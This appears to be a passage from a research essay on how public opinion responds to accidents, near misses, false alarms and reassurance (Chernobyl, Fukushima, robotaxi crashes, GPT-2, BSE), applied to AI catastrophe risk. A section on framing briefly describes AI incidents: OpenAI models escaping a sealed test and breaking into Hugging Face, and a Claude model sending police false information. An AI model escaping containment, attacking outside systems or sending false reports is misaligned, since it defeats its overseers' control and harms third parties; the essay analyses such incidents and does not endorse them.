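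Reactions to Chernobyl were similar. Greece received less fallout than Germany or Austria, but it had many undecided people and its attitudes changed sharply. In France and Ireland, where views were more settled, there was much less concern. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from a small number of countries and is hard to separate from the effects of fallout. Italy, for example, had plenty of both fallout and undecided people. Renn was also writing too soon to know which changes would last.

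*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) reports surveys of a sample of Dutch citizens two months before the accident and one month, six months and 19 months after it. Their attitudes to nuclear energy hardened in the first month, softened by the sixth, and by the end of 1987 were more hostile than in any earlier survey. But their estimates of the probability of a catastrophic accident at a Dutch plant jumped after Chernobyl and kept rising throughout. At six months, a measure of general attitudes would therefore have suggested that alarm was fading, even though people's belief in a catastrophe was still growing.

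This is the closest the nuclear record comes to a repeated question about belief in catastrophe, and it shows the most persistent effect. That effect followed a real catastrophe, so it is a poor guide to what a smaller accident would do. The result in the abstract fits Dutch election surveys. Good Authority's *Nuclear accidents and support for nuclear power* reports that voters in those surveys turned sharply against new plants after Chernobyl and stayed opposed for about a decade. Parties opposed to nuclear energy had tried to make it an election issue, so the accident may have stayed in people's minds partly because politicians kept bringing it up.

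The Dutch researchers also found only a weak relationship between how much people said their attitudes had changed and how much those attitudes had actually changed. This undermines polls that ask people whether an event changed their minds. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports that after Three Mile Island, 42% of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said it had made no difference. Neither group's answers can be taken at face value, nor can those of people who tell pollsters that an AI incident changed their minds.

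People opposed nuclear power mainly for reasons other than personal fear. In a national sample of West Germans, only 15% were convinced that fallout from Chernobyl would harm their own health, yet more than 70% wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear energy. Renn thought some of this opposition came from anger at confused and contradictory official advice, which people directed at the technology.

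### Fukushima

Most people in rich countries had heard about nuclear accidents for decades by the time an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima plant in March 2011. Support and trust collapsed in Japan after the accident, while British attitudes changed little. In a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, analysed in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, support for nuclear power fell more in countries closer to Japan and in countries that were building new reactors. The size of the drop did not depend on whether a country already had nuclear power or how free its press was.

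*Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) reports on 463 people in Switzerland who answered postal surveys in autumn 2010, before the Fukushima accident, and then immediately after it and in October 2011. The accident made them less favourable to nuclear power, but *Public preference of electricity options* (2014) calls the effect only moderate and contrasts it with several other studies that found growing opposition.

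*How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) measured trust and perceived risks and benefits in a larger Swiss sample of 790 people, five months before the accident and directly after it. Trust strongly influenced how people judged the risks and benefits at both times, and those judgments influenced whether they accepted nuclear power. People's existing trust in the industry therefore helped determine how they interpreted the accident.

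Some people did stop supporting nuclear power for a long time. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, studied Swiss people who had supported it 15 months before Fukushima and were opposed or undecided 20 months after. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* notes that within a year of the accident, Swiss media were already writing about the benefits of nuclear energy as much as before, although they still paid a lot of attention to its drawbacks.

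Government decisions can last longer than the alarm that prompted them. After Fukushima, the German government quickly shut seven of the country's 17 nuclear plants and promised to close the rest by 2022, reversing a decision it had made five months earlier. Italy closed all its plants after a referendum that followed Chernobyl. Japan shut down every reactor after Fukushima and later reopened some.

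### Decades later

The long-run trend in American opinion since the 1980s has depended little on accidents. Support for nuclear power fell from 55% in 1989 to 45% in 1999, according to an Associated Press poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999), although no accident on the scale of Chernobyl happened in that period. In both years, half of Americans thought a serious accident at a US plant was likely, even though 60% in 1999 thought the plants had become safer. Gallup (2019) found Americans evenly split, with 49% on each side. Support has since reached a record high in Bisconti Research's polls, according to its *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy*.

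Energy needs probably explain much of this movement. Bisconti says that by 1982 few Americans saw any need for new plants, and that interest revived when opinion leaders began to see nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. Bisconti is also more positive than Renn about opinion after Chernobyl, reporting that American confidence in plant safety rose after the accident and that general support recovered by the autumn. Bisconti's industry link is a reason for caution, but the two accounts could both be the result of different survey questions. Resources found that after Three Mile Island, the share of Americans opposed to new plants varied by 40 points depending on how strongly the question promised that the plants would be safe.

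### Tempe and San Francisco

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. FI Showroom's *AAA* (2018) opens with her death, then reports on a survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA). The AAA regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

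| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Event since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 78% | |
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Death in Tempe |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2020 | about 60% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Cruise injury |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

Fear of riding in self-driving cars did not change between 2016 and early 2017 (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). It then fell by 15 points in less than a year, but the Tempe crash reversed much of that progress (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) attributed the ten-point rise in fear to several "high-profile incidents", the worst of which was the Tempe death. The rise is too large to be chance in a survey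 of this kind, which had a margin of error of 4.4 points in 2025.

Most of the rise in fear remained a year later, when AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) concluded that attitudes had "not rebounded". The rise had disappeared by the next survey. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reported that 12% of drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle and 28% didn't know how they felt, which leaves about 60% who were afraid. Part of that drop may come from more people choosing "don't know" rather than feeling safer. Taken at face value, the surveys show that the alarm lasted between one and two years.

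The Cruise injury had no visible effect on fear of self-driving cars. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports that fear jumped from 55% in the 2022 survey to 68% in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey came before the injury, and the first one after it found 66%. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) says fear had "not decreased since spiking last year". A separate index from the market research company JD Power, which runs from 0 to 100, rose slightly from 37 in 2023 to 39 in 2024.

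Several differences between the two accidents could explain this. Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The woman in San Francisco survived, and a human driver had hit her before the self-driving car did. By 2023, so many Americans were already afraid of self-driving cars that fewer could become afraid.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days after Herzberg's death, and prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the San Francisco injury, saying the company had misrepresented safety information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. As with nuclear power, decisions made within weeks can end a company or programme even where national polls hardly move.

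### Six years of answers

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that the association founded, runs a separate survey of about 2,000 people a year, and its results were gloomier. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers' trust in vehicles that drive themselves, either fully or fully under some conditions, fell over those years, as did their comfort with the idea of a driverless taxi. Trust in systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge rose, as did comfort with driverless trains. People seem to distinguish between kinds of automation more than Longoni's participants distinguished between algorithms.

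The foundation suggests that news about robotaxis passing stopped school buses or driving through police scenes may have put people off. It did not test this, and the decline spans too many years for any single crash to explain it.

It also included 316 drivers who said, once in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025, which of six levels of automation they would prefer in their own car. About 42% gave the same answer both times, 35% chose a lower level and 23% a higher one. Of those who first wanted full self-driving, 43% still did. Some of this movement is inevitable, because a person at the top of the scale can only go down. Even so, people's earlier answers predicted their later ones much less reliably than the steady averages suggest.

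### Robotaxis after 2023

Successes accumulated after the crashes, and by 2026 anyone could hail a driverless taxi in Phoenix, San Francisco, Austin and several other US cities. Batur and Pendyala (2026), in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults early that year and found that 7% had ridden in one. Among those riders, 72% said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of other respondents.

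Only 7% of adults had ridden in a robotaxi, so even if riding caused the entire 51-point gap in comfort between riders and others, it would have raised national comfort by only about 3.6 points, from 21% to the 24.7% that the survey found. The true effect is surely smaller, since people who were already comfortable were more likely to try a robotaxi. Riders were just as likely as others to want a way to take manual control and to want local communities to have a say.

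Other surveys in 2026 also found that familiarity with the idea of driverless cars has spread faster than trust in them. In February, Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reported that 71% would be uncomfortable in one. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) found the same reluctance in Los Angeles County, where robotaxis were on the streets. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) put its confidence index at 39, unchanged since 2024, although 58% of people could correctly identify full automation, up from 43%. However, Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026) suggested that Americans might be warming to them, and YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that more people would consider using Waymo, the largest service, even as their impression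 of it got worse.

Slovic's asymmetry principle may partly explain this. After the Tempe crash, an AAA spokesperson quoted in Informed Infrastructure's *Survey* said that headlines about tragic failures tend to get more attention than those about "incremental successes".

### From crashes to catastrophe

Self-driving cars are a weak analogy for catastrophic AI risk because the harm people fear from them is a crash, and crashes can be counted. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 250 million robotaxi miles without a death would be strong evidence (at the usual 95% level) that the fleet was safer than the average driver. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so there is no rate to estimate, and harmless use of today's chatbots can't provide one.

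Nuclear accidents are a closer comparison for AI. Like the Hugging Face attack, Three Mile Island mattered mainly as a warning of a larger accident. If an AI control failure had a similar effect, support for AI development might fall sharply for a few weeks, with about half of the loss remaining after nine months. But one accident in one country is weak evidence for a forecast, and support for building plants is different from belief in catastrophe. Chernobyl was itself the larger accident, so the long-lasting Dutch response to it shows what people believe after a catastrophe, when a warning would come too late to help.

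Renn's inoculation pattern may apply more directly because it concerns people, not machines. If it does, a control failure would affect Americans without a settled view of AI the longest, and would affect those with settled views only briefly. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction risk would then make each new incident less likely to shift national opinion.

It also matters whether people can avoid the technology. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that 53% of US drivers told AAA in 2025 that they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Being able to refuse a ride lets them live with a technology they distrust, but it doesn't protect pedestrians, and the people hurt in Tempe and San Francisco were both on foot. Nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe either. The West Germans who wanted to freeze nuclear power did not fear for their own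 health, which suggests that people can object strongly to a shared danger even when they don't expect it to reach them.

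## What people conclude when a predicted harm does not happen

The accidents at Chernobyl and Tempe killed people. Most AI control failures that have reached the news did far less damage, and many warnings about AI have not come true so far. People might relax after either a near miss or a false alarm. A near miss is a failure that could have ended in disaster but did not, and a false alarm is a warning of a disaster that does not happen. Researchers have studied both mainly with storms, which threaten the same places repeatedly.

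### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, had students and NASA staff rate the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both above the one who failed. In a later experiment, everyone saw the same data on how often a piece of equipment failed, and some also read about earlier near misses. Those who did were more likely to choose the risky option. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses lower the risk people feel, even when the stated probability stays the same.

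A harmless outcome is usually only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a woman on the coast thinks each approaching hurricane has either a 10% or a 30% chance of flooding her house, and finds both figures equally plausible, so her average estimate is 20%. If a hurricane approaches and the house stays dry, her estimate for the next one should fall to just under 19%. If she then cancels her flood insurance, she is probably giving too much weight to one harmless outcome.

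*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people's response to a near miss depends on whether they see it as a disaster that did not happen (a "resilient" near miss) or as one that almost did (a "vulnerable" near miss). After a hurricane weakens just offshore, for example, a resident might read that the storm passed and did no damage, or that it would have flooded the street had it weakened six hours later. Both accounts can be true. In experiments on hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling, people who read the first kind of account took more risks, while the second kind encouraged precautions.

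Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* that people who read about a harmless near miss in an earlier storm were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about earlier storms. They were also more optimistic in general, but no more willing to take risk for its own sake. If people respond to AI incidents the same way, a company that discloses a harmless one could leave readers less cautious than if it had said nothing.

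Most research on how people interpret near misses uses imaginary scenarios, and a real hurricane reassured people less. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* therefore goes too far in calling the research "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. In late August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to hit Florida, and it grew to the highest category, but it never made landfall there. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone areas while the storm approached and questioned 255 of them again some months later. Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Estimates of the likelihood of a flood and of the cost of repairs also fell, but chance could explain those drops.

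Some of that fall in worry was probably relief that the storm had gone. Without interviews from before the threat, nobody can tell whether residents ended up less worried than they had been at the start of the summer. The result does fit Dillon's explanation in *Close encounters* that near misses change how dangerous a hazard seems but not how likely people think it is. An AI poll that asked only for probabilities could therefore miss the effect of a near miss, which a question about worry might pick up.

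### Two accounts of the same incident

These experiments suggest another way for failures to reassure people. A chatbot's arithmetic mistake may reassure them because it makes AI look weak, but an escaped agent may reassure them because nothing terrible followed. Branwen's argument about warning shots depends on people reasoning the second way. Whether they do may depend on how a company or newspaper describes the incident.

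| Incident | Account that invites "we escaped" | Account that invites "we nearly did not" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | A spam filter caught the tip and no investigator saw it | A model sent the police false information about an unsolved case, and they did not find out for over eleven weeks |
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | The models only wanted help with a test, and the immediate consequences were limited | The models got out of a supposedly sealed test and broke into another company, which did not know whose they were |

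Every statement in the table is accurate, and a fair report would include both columns. The experiments suggest that the right-hand accounts would worry people more, particularly the one about Hugging Face, because a break-in is visible harm. A false tip in a spam folder is closer to the harmless near miss that made people complacent.

Reports can also differ in what they say stopped the harm. Dillon and Tinsley define a near miss as an event that ends well largely by chance. If a safeguard stopped the harm, and would have done so every time, the incident is better evidence that the safeguard works. The filter in "the spam filter caught it" belonged to the police, and Anthropic had not arranged for it to catch its model's mistakes. A reader who had assumed the filter was a safeguard might feel less reassured after learning this.

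The storm experiments may still be a poor guide to AI. People generally agree on what would have happened had the hurricane kept its strength. Connecting a false police tip to human extinction requires a long series of events that has never occurred, and many readers would reject some of the steps. An account in which detectives waste a week on the tip is easier to believe but gives readers no reason to fear catastrophe. Nobody appears to have tested the two kinds of account on AI incidents. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-like language did not substantially change people's fears about AI, so wording may matter less for AI than for storms.

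Dillon raises another open question, which is what interpretation would prevail when a group discusses a near miss that some members saw as an escape and others as a close call. After an AI incident, most people hear both interpretations from commentators who already disagree.

### Crying wolf

An evacuation alarm sounded repeatedly in the small city of Carnation, Washington. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up". In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, one resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew waiting was probably the wrong decision.

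Tornado warnings are a good test of whether this happens more widely, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher proportion of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false alarm ratio raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%.

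In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed residents within a month of severe storms and found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action when warned. They estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher cuts the odds of acting by about 18%, so if 70% of people would otherwise have acted, about 66% would.

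The same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false, and their ratings were not reliably related to the true figure after controlling for other factors. People may learn from experience to ignore warnings without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people slower to take shelter. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the finding.

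A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the same effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and county false alarm ratios did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. The surveys were online, and some respondents may have been recalling warnings from long before, so their answers could be less accurate than those Trainor and colleagues collected. Earlier hurricane research also found little sign of the effect. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed them. Dillon describes a study that found this false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran came later that year.

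In the laboratory, researchers can control how many false alarms people see. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on untreated roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer aid advised the students, and the researchers varied the chance of a freeze at which it recommended salting. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

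| Aid recommends salt when the chance of a freeze is at least | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezes missed | Average trust in the forecast (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but by less than half a point. People made worse decisions when false alarms were most or least common. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which removed 11 false alarms, made no significant difference to how well people decided or how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of a freeze improved both. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as calling this the first evidence of a significant cry-wolf effect on weather decisions in a controlled experiment,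 and describing the effect as moderate.

False alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive to warnings, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The casualty figures are the most worrying evidence, but they are also the least direct.

The table also shows that a good warning system can be wrong most of the time, so anyone who issues sensible warnings about a catastrophe should expect to look foolish often. The best advice, at the 20% threshold, produced 29 false alarms in 45 recommendations. If a precaution costs a hundredth as much as the disaster it prevents, it is worth taking at a 1% chance, and 99 of every 100 warnings at that level will be false alarms.

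### GPT-2

The best-known false alarm in AI, if it was one, came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could plausibly continue a passage of text, but released only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model for things like fake news, spam and impersonation. Headlines said OpenAI thought the model was "too dangerous" to release, which was blunter than the company's own explanation. Other researchers joked that their own modest projects were too dangerous to publish, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity or making its work harder to check. The company released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

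Whether OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm depends on the definition. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if the tornado arrives outside the period the warning covered. By that standard the warning was false, since GPT-2 itself did little harm. But people have since used more powerful models for fake news and spam, so the warning could also be called early.

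A predicted harm may also fail to happen because precautions worked. Evacuating people does not change a hurricane's course, but withholding an AI model for nine months makes it harder to misuse during that time and gives researchers time to study it. Anyone who warns about AI and then acts on the warning will have trouble showing afterwards that the danger was real.

People who heard that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless could draw different conclusions about OpenAI. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, about 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong, and 35% described a warning nobody should have given. Some in the second group thought weather forecasters had lied to them. OpenAI was more open to that suspicion than forecasters are, because it was developing the technology it warned about and could gain from making it sound powerful.

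There is little evidence that GPT-2 changed how the public received later warnings. Critics still bring it up when a company describes a new model as dangerous, but they might have been just as sceptical without it. Public concern about AI still jumped in 2023, four years after the episode, so it clearly did not make the public ignore warnings. Concern might have risen further without GPT-2, but most people had probably never heard of it. The false alarm is more likely to have affected researchers and technology journalists, who did remember it. Because they help everyone else interpret new warnings, any loss of trust among them could have spread to the public.

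### Warnings about something that can happen only once

All this research concerns recurring hazards, where forecasters who give a false alarm can regain trust with an accurate warning later. An extinction warning can never earn trust this way, because nobody would be left to notice that it was right. As long as people survive, every such warning will look like a false alarm. A correct warning of a disaster that left survivors, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of control, could be vindicated, but too late to be useful.

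Warnings that give a probability should hold up better than flat predictions. Someone might think that an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% are equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, their confidence in the expert should fall only from 50% to 47%. If the expert had said 90%, it should fall to 9%. Evan Hubinger's public estimate of more than 10% within a decade is therefore hard to discredit, provided people remember the number. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade has a date but no probability. In 2030 some people will probably treat it as a failed prediction, even though it was only a warning that this could happen.

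LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that stating probabilities helps, but their students saw 60 forecasts and could learn how often events given a 20% chance happen. People get no such practice with AI catastrophes. The closest comparison in the tornado research may be the roughly 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents who lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. Overall, the study found no sign that people in counties with more false alarms ignored warnings, but it did not report on this group separately. These people also knew that tornadoes had destroyed towns elsewhere, and there is no comparable record for an AI catastrophe.

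## Whether reassurance from officials and companies works

Warnings and reassurances both lose credibility when events contradict them. After an accident, officials and companies often issue reassurance messages, which are statements meant to lower concern about a hazard. Some say the danger is small, and others describe precautions against it. Researchers have tested both kinds most thoroughly on radiation from mobile phones.

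### Precautions against mobile phone radiation

Mobile phones and masts give off radiofrequency electromagnetic fields. The only biological effect researchers have consistently found is tissue heating, and many countries set legal limits to prevent harm from it. But scientists can't entirely rule out long-term effects on heavy users. Radiation agencies therefore tell the public that the limits protect their health, but also suggest ways to reduce exposure, such as keeping calls short or using a headset.

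Precautionary advice can alarm people because it implies a danger. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, 2016) describes a focus group in which one participant called it "quite contradictory" to say there was no evidence of risk and then recommend caution. Another suspected that officials knew more than they were admitting. One theory is that people find it uncomfortable to believe both that the exposure limits are safe and that they should take precautions, so they give up one belief. Those who stop believing the limits are safe become more worried.

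Experiments from Austria and Germany, published by Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schuetz in 2005, suggested that describing precautions can alarm people. Some participants read a basic text about mobile phone radiation, and others read the same text with precautions added, such as stricter limits. The second group thought the radiation was more dangerous and had less trust in the authorities' protection of public health. Later studies have disagreed about the effect on trust, according to *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025). Most of the early experiments also used students or whoever was easy to recruit.

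Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013), in *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, ran a larger experiment in nine countries. They varied which precautions people read about, if any, how the text presented them, and whether people rated phones or masts first. Reading about precautions raised concern in some countries but not in others, and the effects were weak. The researchers found no support for the idea that precautions calm people. A government that tightens a safety limit purely to reassure the public may therefore fail to do so.

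### Explaining the precautions

Boehmert and two colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Wollongong tried to improve the message. They randomly assigned 1,717 Australians to six groups. One group read nothing. The other five read that the current limits are safe, and four of these also read about precautions. Two of those four read that the agency mentions precautions to help people who want to reduce their exposure, not because science shows they need to, and two read how well the precautions work.

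Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how dangerous the fields from a phone are during a call. They rated the danger in general, to someone who takes no precautions, and to someone who does.

| What people read | Danger in general | Danger without precautions | Danger with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.07 | 4.30 | 3.08 |
| The limits are safe | 4.21 | 4.51 | 3.19 |
| The same, plus precautions | 4.35 | 4.55 | 3.11 |
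| The same, plus why the agency mentions them | 4.20 | 4.49 | 3.01 |
| Precautions, plus how well they work | 4.50 | 5.05 | 3.03 |
| Precautions, plus both explanations | 4.49 | 5.03 | 3.08 |

The statement that the limits are safe did not lower ratings of danger. People who read it rated the danger slightly higher than people who read nothing, and those who also read about precautions rated it slightly higher still, but chance could explain these differences. With about 280 people each, the groups were too small to detect such small effects reliably. Explaining the agency's motives, which was meant to remove the apparent contradiction, made no significant difference either.

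People who were told how well the precautions work rated the danger without them half a point higher, the largest effect in the experiment. One passage explained that moving a phone from one to ten centimetres from the ear cuts the power the ear absorbs to about a hundredth. The researchers had hoped this would reassure people. According to KIT's *Technology Communication* (2016), people instead took it as a sign that their own phone was dangerous, and Boehmert called such messages "a double-edged sword".

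This result can be read more favourably. The explanation did not change how dangerous people thought a phone was for someone who takes precautions. It widened the gap between the two ratings from about 1.4 points to 2.0, so readers had learned that a headset makes a difference, which is true. Whether that counts as needless alarm depends on whether the fields are harmful.

The same group also tested whether precautionary advice could make people feel ill. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues sat 137 people in front of a fake wifi router that gave off no signal. Those who had read official advice to reduce their exposure reported no more symptoms than those who had read only basic information. Earlier researchers had found that a misleading news report on the dangers of wifi could produce symptoms in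 anxious people. Official advice seems to have a much weaker effect than a frightening news report, although an experiment with 137 people could have missed a small effect.

The most recent large test concerned 5G mobile networks. In spring 2024, Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues gave 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece a text from an invented radiation agency, and about half of each group also read six precautions. They compared the two halves in each country on three measures of perceived risk and one of trust.

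Only one of the eight comparisons showed an effect. Germans who had read the precautions rated the danger of using a phone without them at 3.56 out of 7, compared with 3.21 for those who had not. The same measure changed in the Australian experiment, and the German result is unlikely to be due to chance, even with eight comparisons. Nothing changed in Greece, where people were more worried about the fields to begin with. Trust in radiation agencies did not fall in either country.

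A 2020 review that Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues describe reached a similar conclusion. Across all the studies, recommending precautions did not significantly change how dangerous people thought electromagnetic fields were in general, but it slightly raised concern about phones and masts. Such advice therefore causes a little alarm, mostly about what happens to people who ignore it.

These experiments can't show how people respond to reassurance after a failure, because none of them involved one. Most participants also weren't thinking much about phone radiation before the researchers brought it up. In an earlier study by Wiedemann, 13% of people were concerned about the fields and often thought about them, while another 30% expressed concern in the questionnaire but seldom thought about the subject. News reports, conversations and survey questions can trigger such concern. Jain's poll suggests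 that fear of AI catastrophe may be similar.

### A consultant's advice

The risk consultant Peter Sandman reached a stronger conclusion than the experimenters. His *Because People Are Concerned* distinguishes a risk's "hazard", roughly how likely and how bad the harm is, from the "outrage" it provokes, which depends on such things as control, fairness and dread. Sandman argues that reducing a small hazard is the wrong way to deal with a lot of outrage, because government precautions more often alarm a worried public than reassure it, even when they are described as "just to be on the safe side".

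Sandman recommends sharing control, admitting mistakes and offering people a range of voluntary precautions to match their level of concern. People feel better when they can do something, even if it achieves little, as long as nobody pretends it is effective.

Vodafone, a mobile phone company, commissioned the essay in 2003, and Sandman had worked for others in the industry. Vodafone could not change the text, and Sandman discloses the conflict of interest. The larger weakness is that the essay relies on his three decades of consulting, because he could find little research on the question. The Australian experiment later tested wording close to the essay's recommendation, presenting the precautions as an option for people who wanted them, and found no significant benefit.

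Voluntary precautions are hard to apply to catastrophic AI risk because no individual can opt out of it. Sharing control is more promising, since giving a local board the power to shut down a nuclear plant increased trust considerably in Slovic's experiment.

### Vaccines and the backfire effect

Vaccine studies, which people sometimes cite as proof that reassurance makes matters worse, tested whether correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly. The precaution experiments tested something different. A message backfires when it moves people in the opposite direction to the one intended, and these experiments are not good examples of that. A precaution does hint at danger, so a reader who becomes more worried may have understood it correctly.

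In 2014 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler and two colleagues published an experiment on 1,759 American parents. Some read an official explanation that there is no evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Others read about the dangers of the diseases, saw pictures of sick children, or read a mother's account of a baby who nearly died of measles. None of these messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child.

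The explanation about autism reduced the false belief. But among parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, it also cut the share who were very likely to vaccinate, from 70% to 45%. Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar pattern for flu vaccine in 2015. Telling people that the vaccine can't give them flu corrected the myth, but it made those most worried about side effects less willing to be vaccinated. Such people may have responded to losing one reason to avoid vaccination by thinking of others.

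Later researchers mostly failed to find backfire effects. When Kathryn Haglin repeated the flu experiment in 2017, the worried participants did not become less willing to have the vaccine. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published tests of corrections to politicians' claims on 52 issues. The more than 10,000 participants generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts did not suit their politics. Nyhan has since written that backfire effects are rare and do not explain why false beliefs persist. More often, people accept a correction but then forget it or do not change what they do.

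The original vaccine results depended on small groups, because the most sceptical parents were a minority of the sample and the researchers divided them among five versions of the experiment. A few dozen unusual answers could have had a large influence. This is a good reason not to expect a true statement about AI to backfire on sceptics, though it doesn't show that the statement would calm them.

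### "Mad cow disease"

Experiments on reassurance last a few minutes and use statements that are true as far as anyone knows. By contrast, British officials assured the public from 1990 to 1996 that beef was safe, and they turned out to be wrong.

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that British vets first identified in cattle in 1986. In February 1989 a group of scientists led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood advised the government that the risk to people was remote, but the implications would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Later that year the government banned the parts of cattle thought most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

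In May 1990 the public learned that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE (mad cow disease), which suggested that BSE might pass to other species. Some schools stopped serving beef. The Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that British beef was safe for everyone, including children and hospital patients. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras.

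Acheson's successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, repeated the assurance in 1993, after dairy farmers had died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a similar illness in humans. By 1995 doctors were seeing CJD in unusually young people. That December the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk" from the beef then on sale.

On March 20, 1996, Dorrell told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of CJD, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. Within a week the European Union banned exports of British beef. The new disease has since killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

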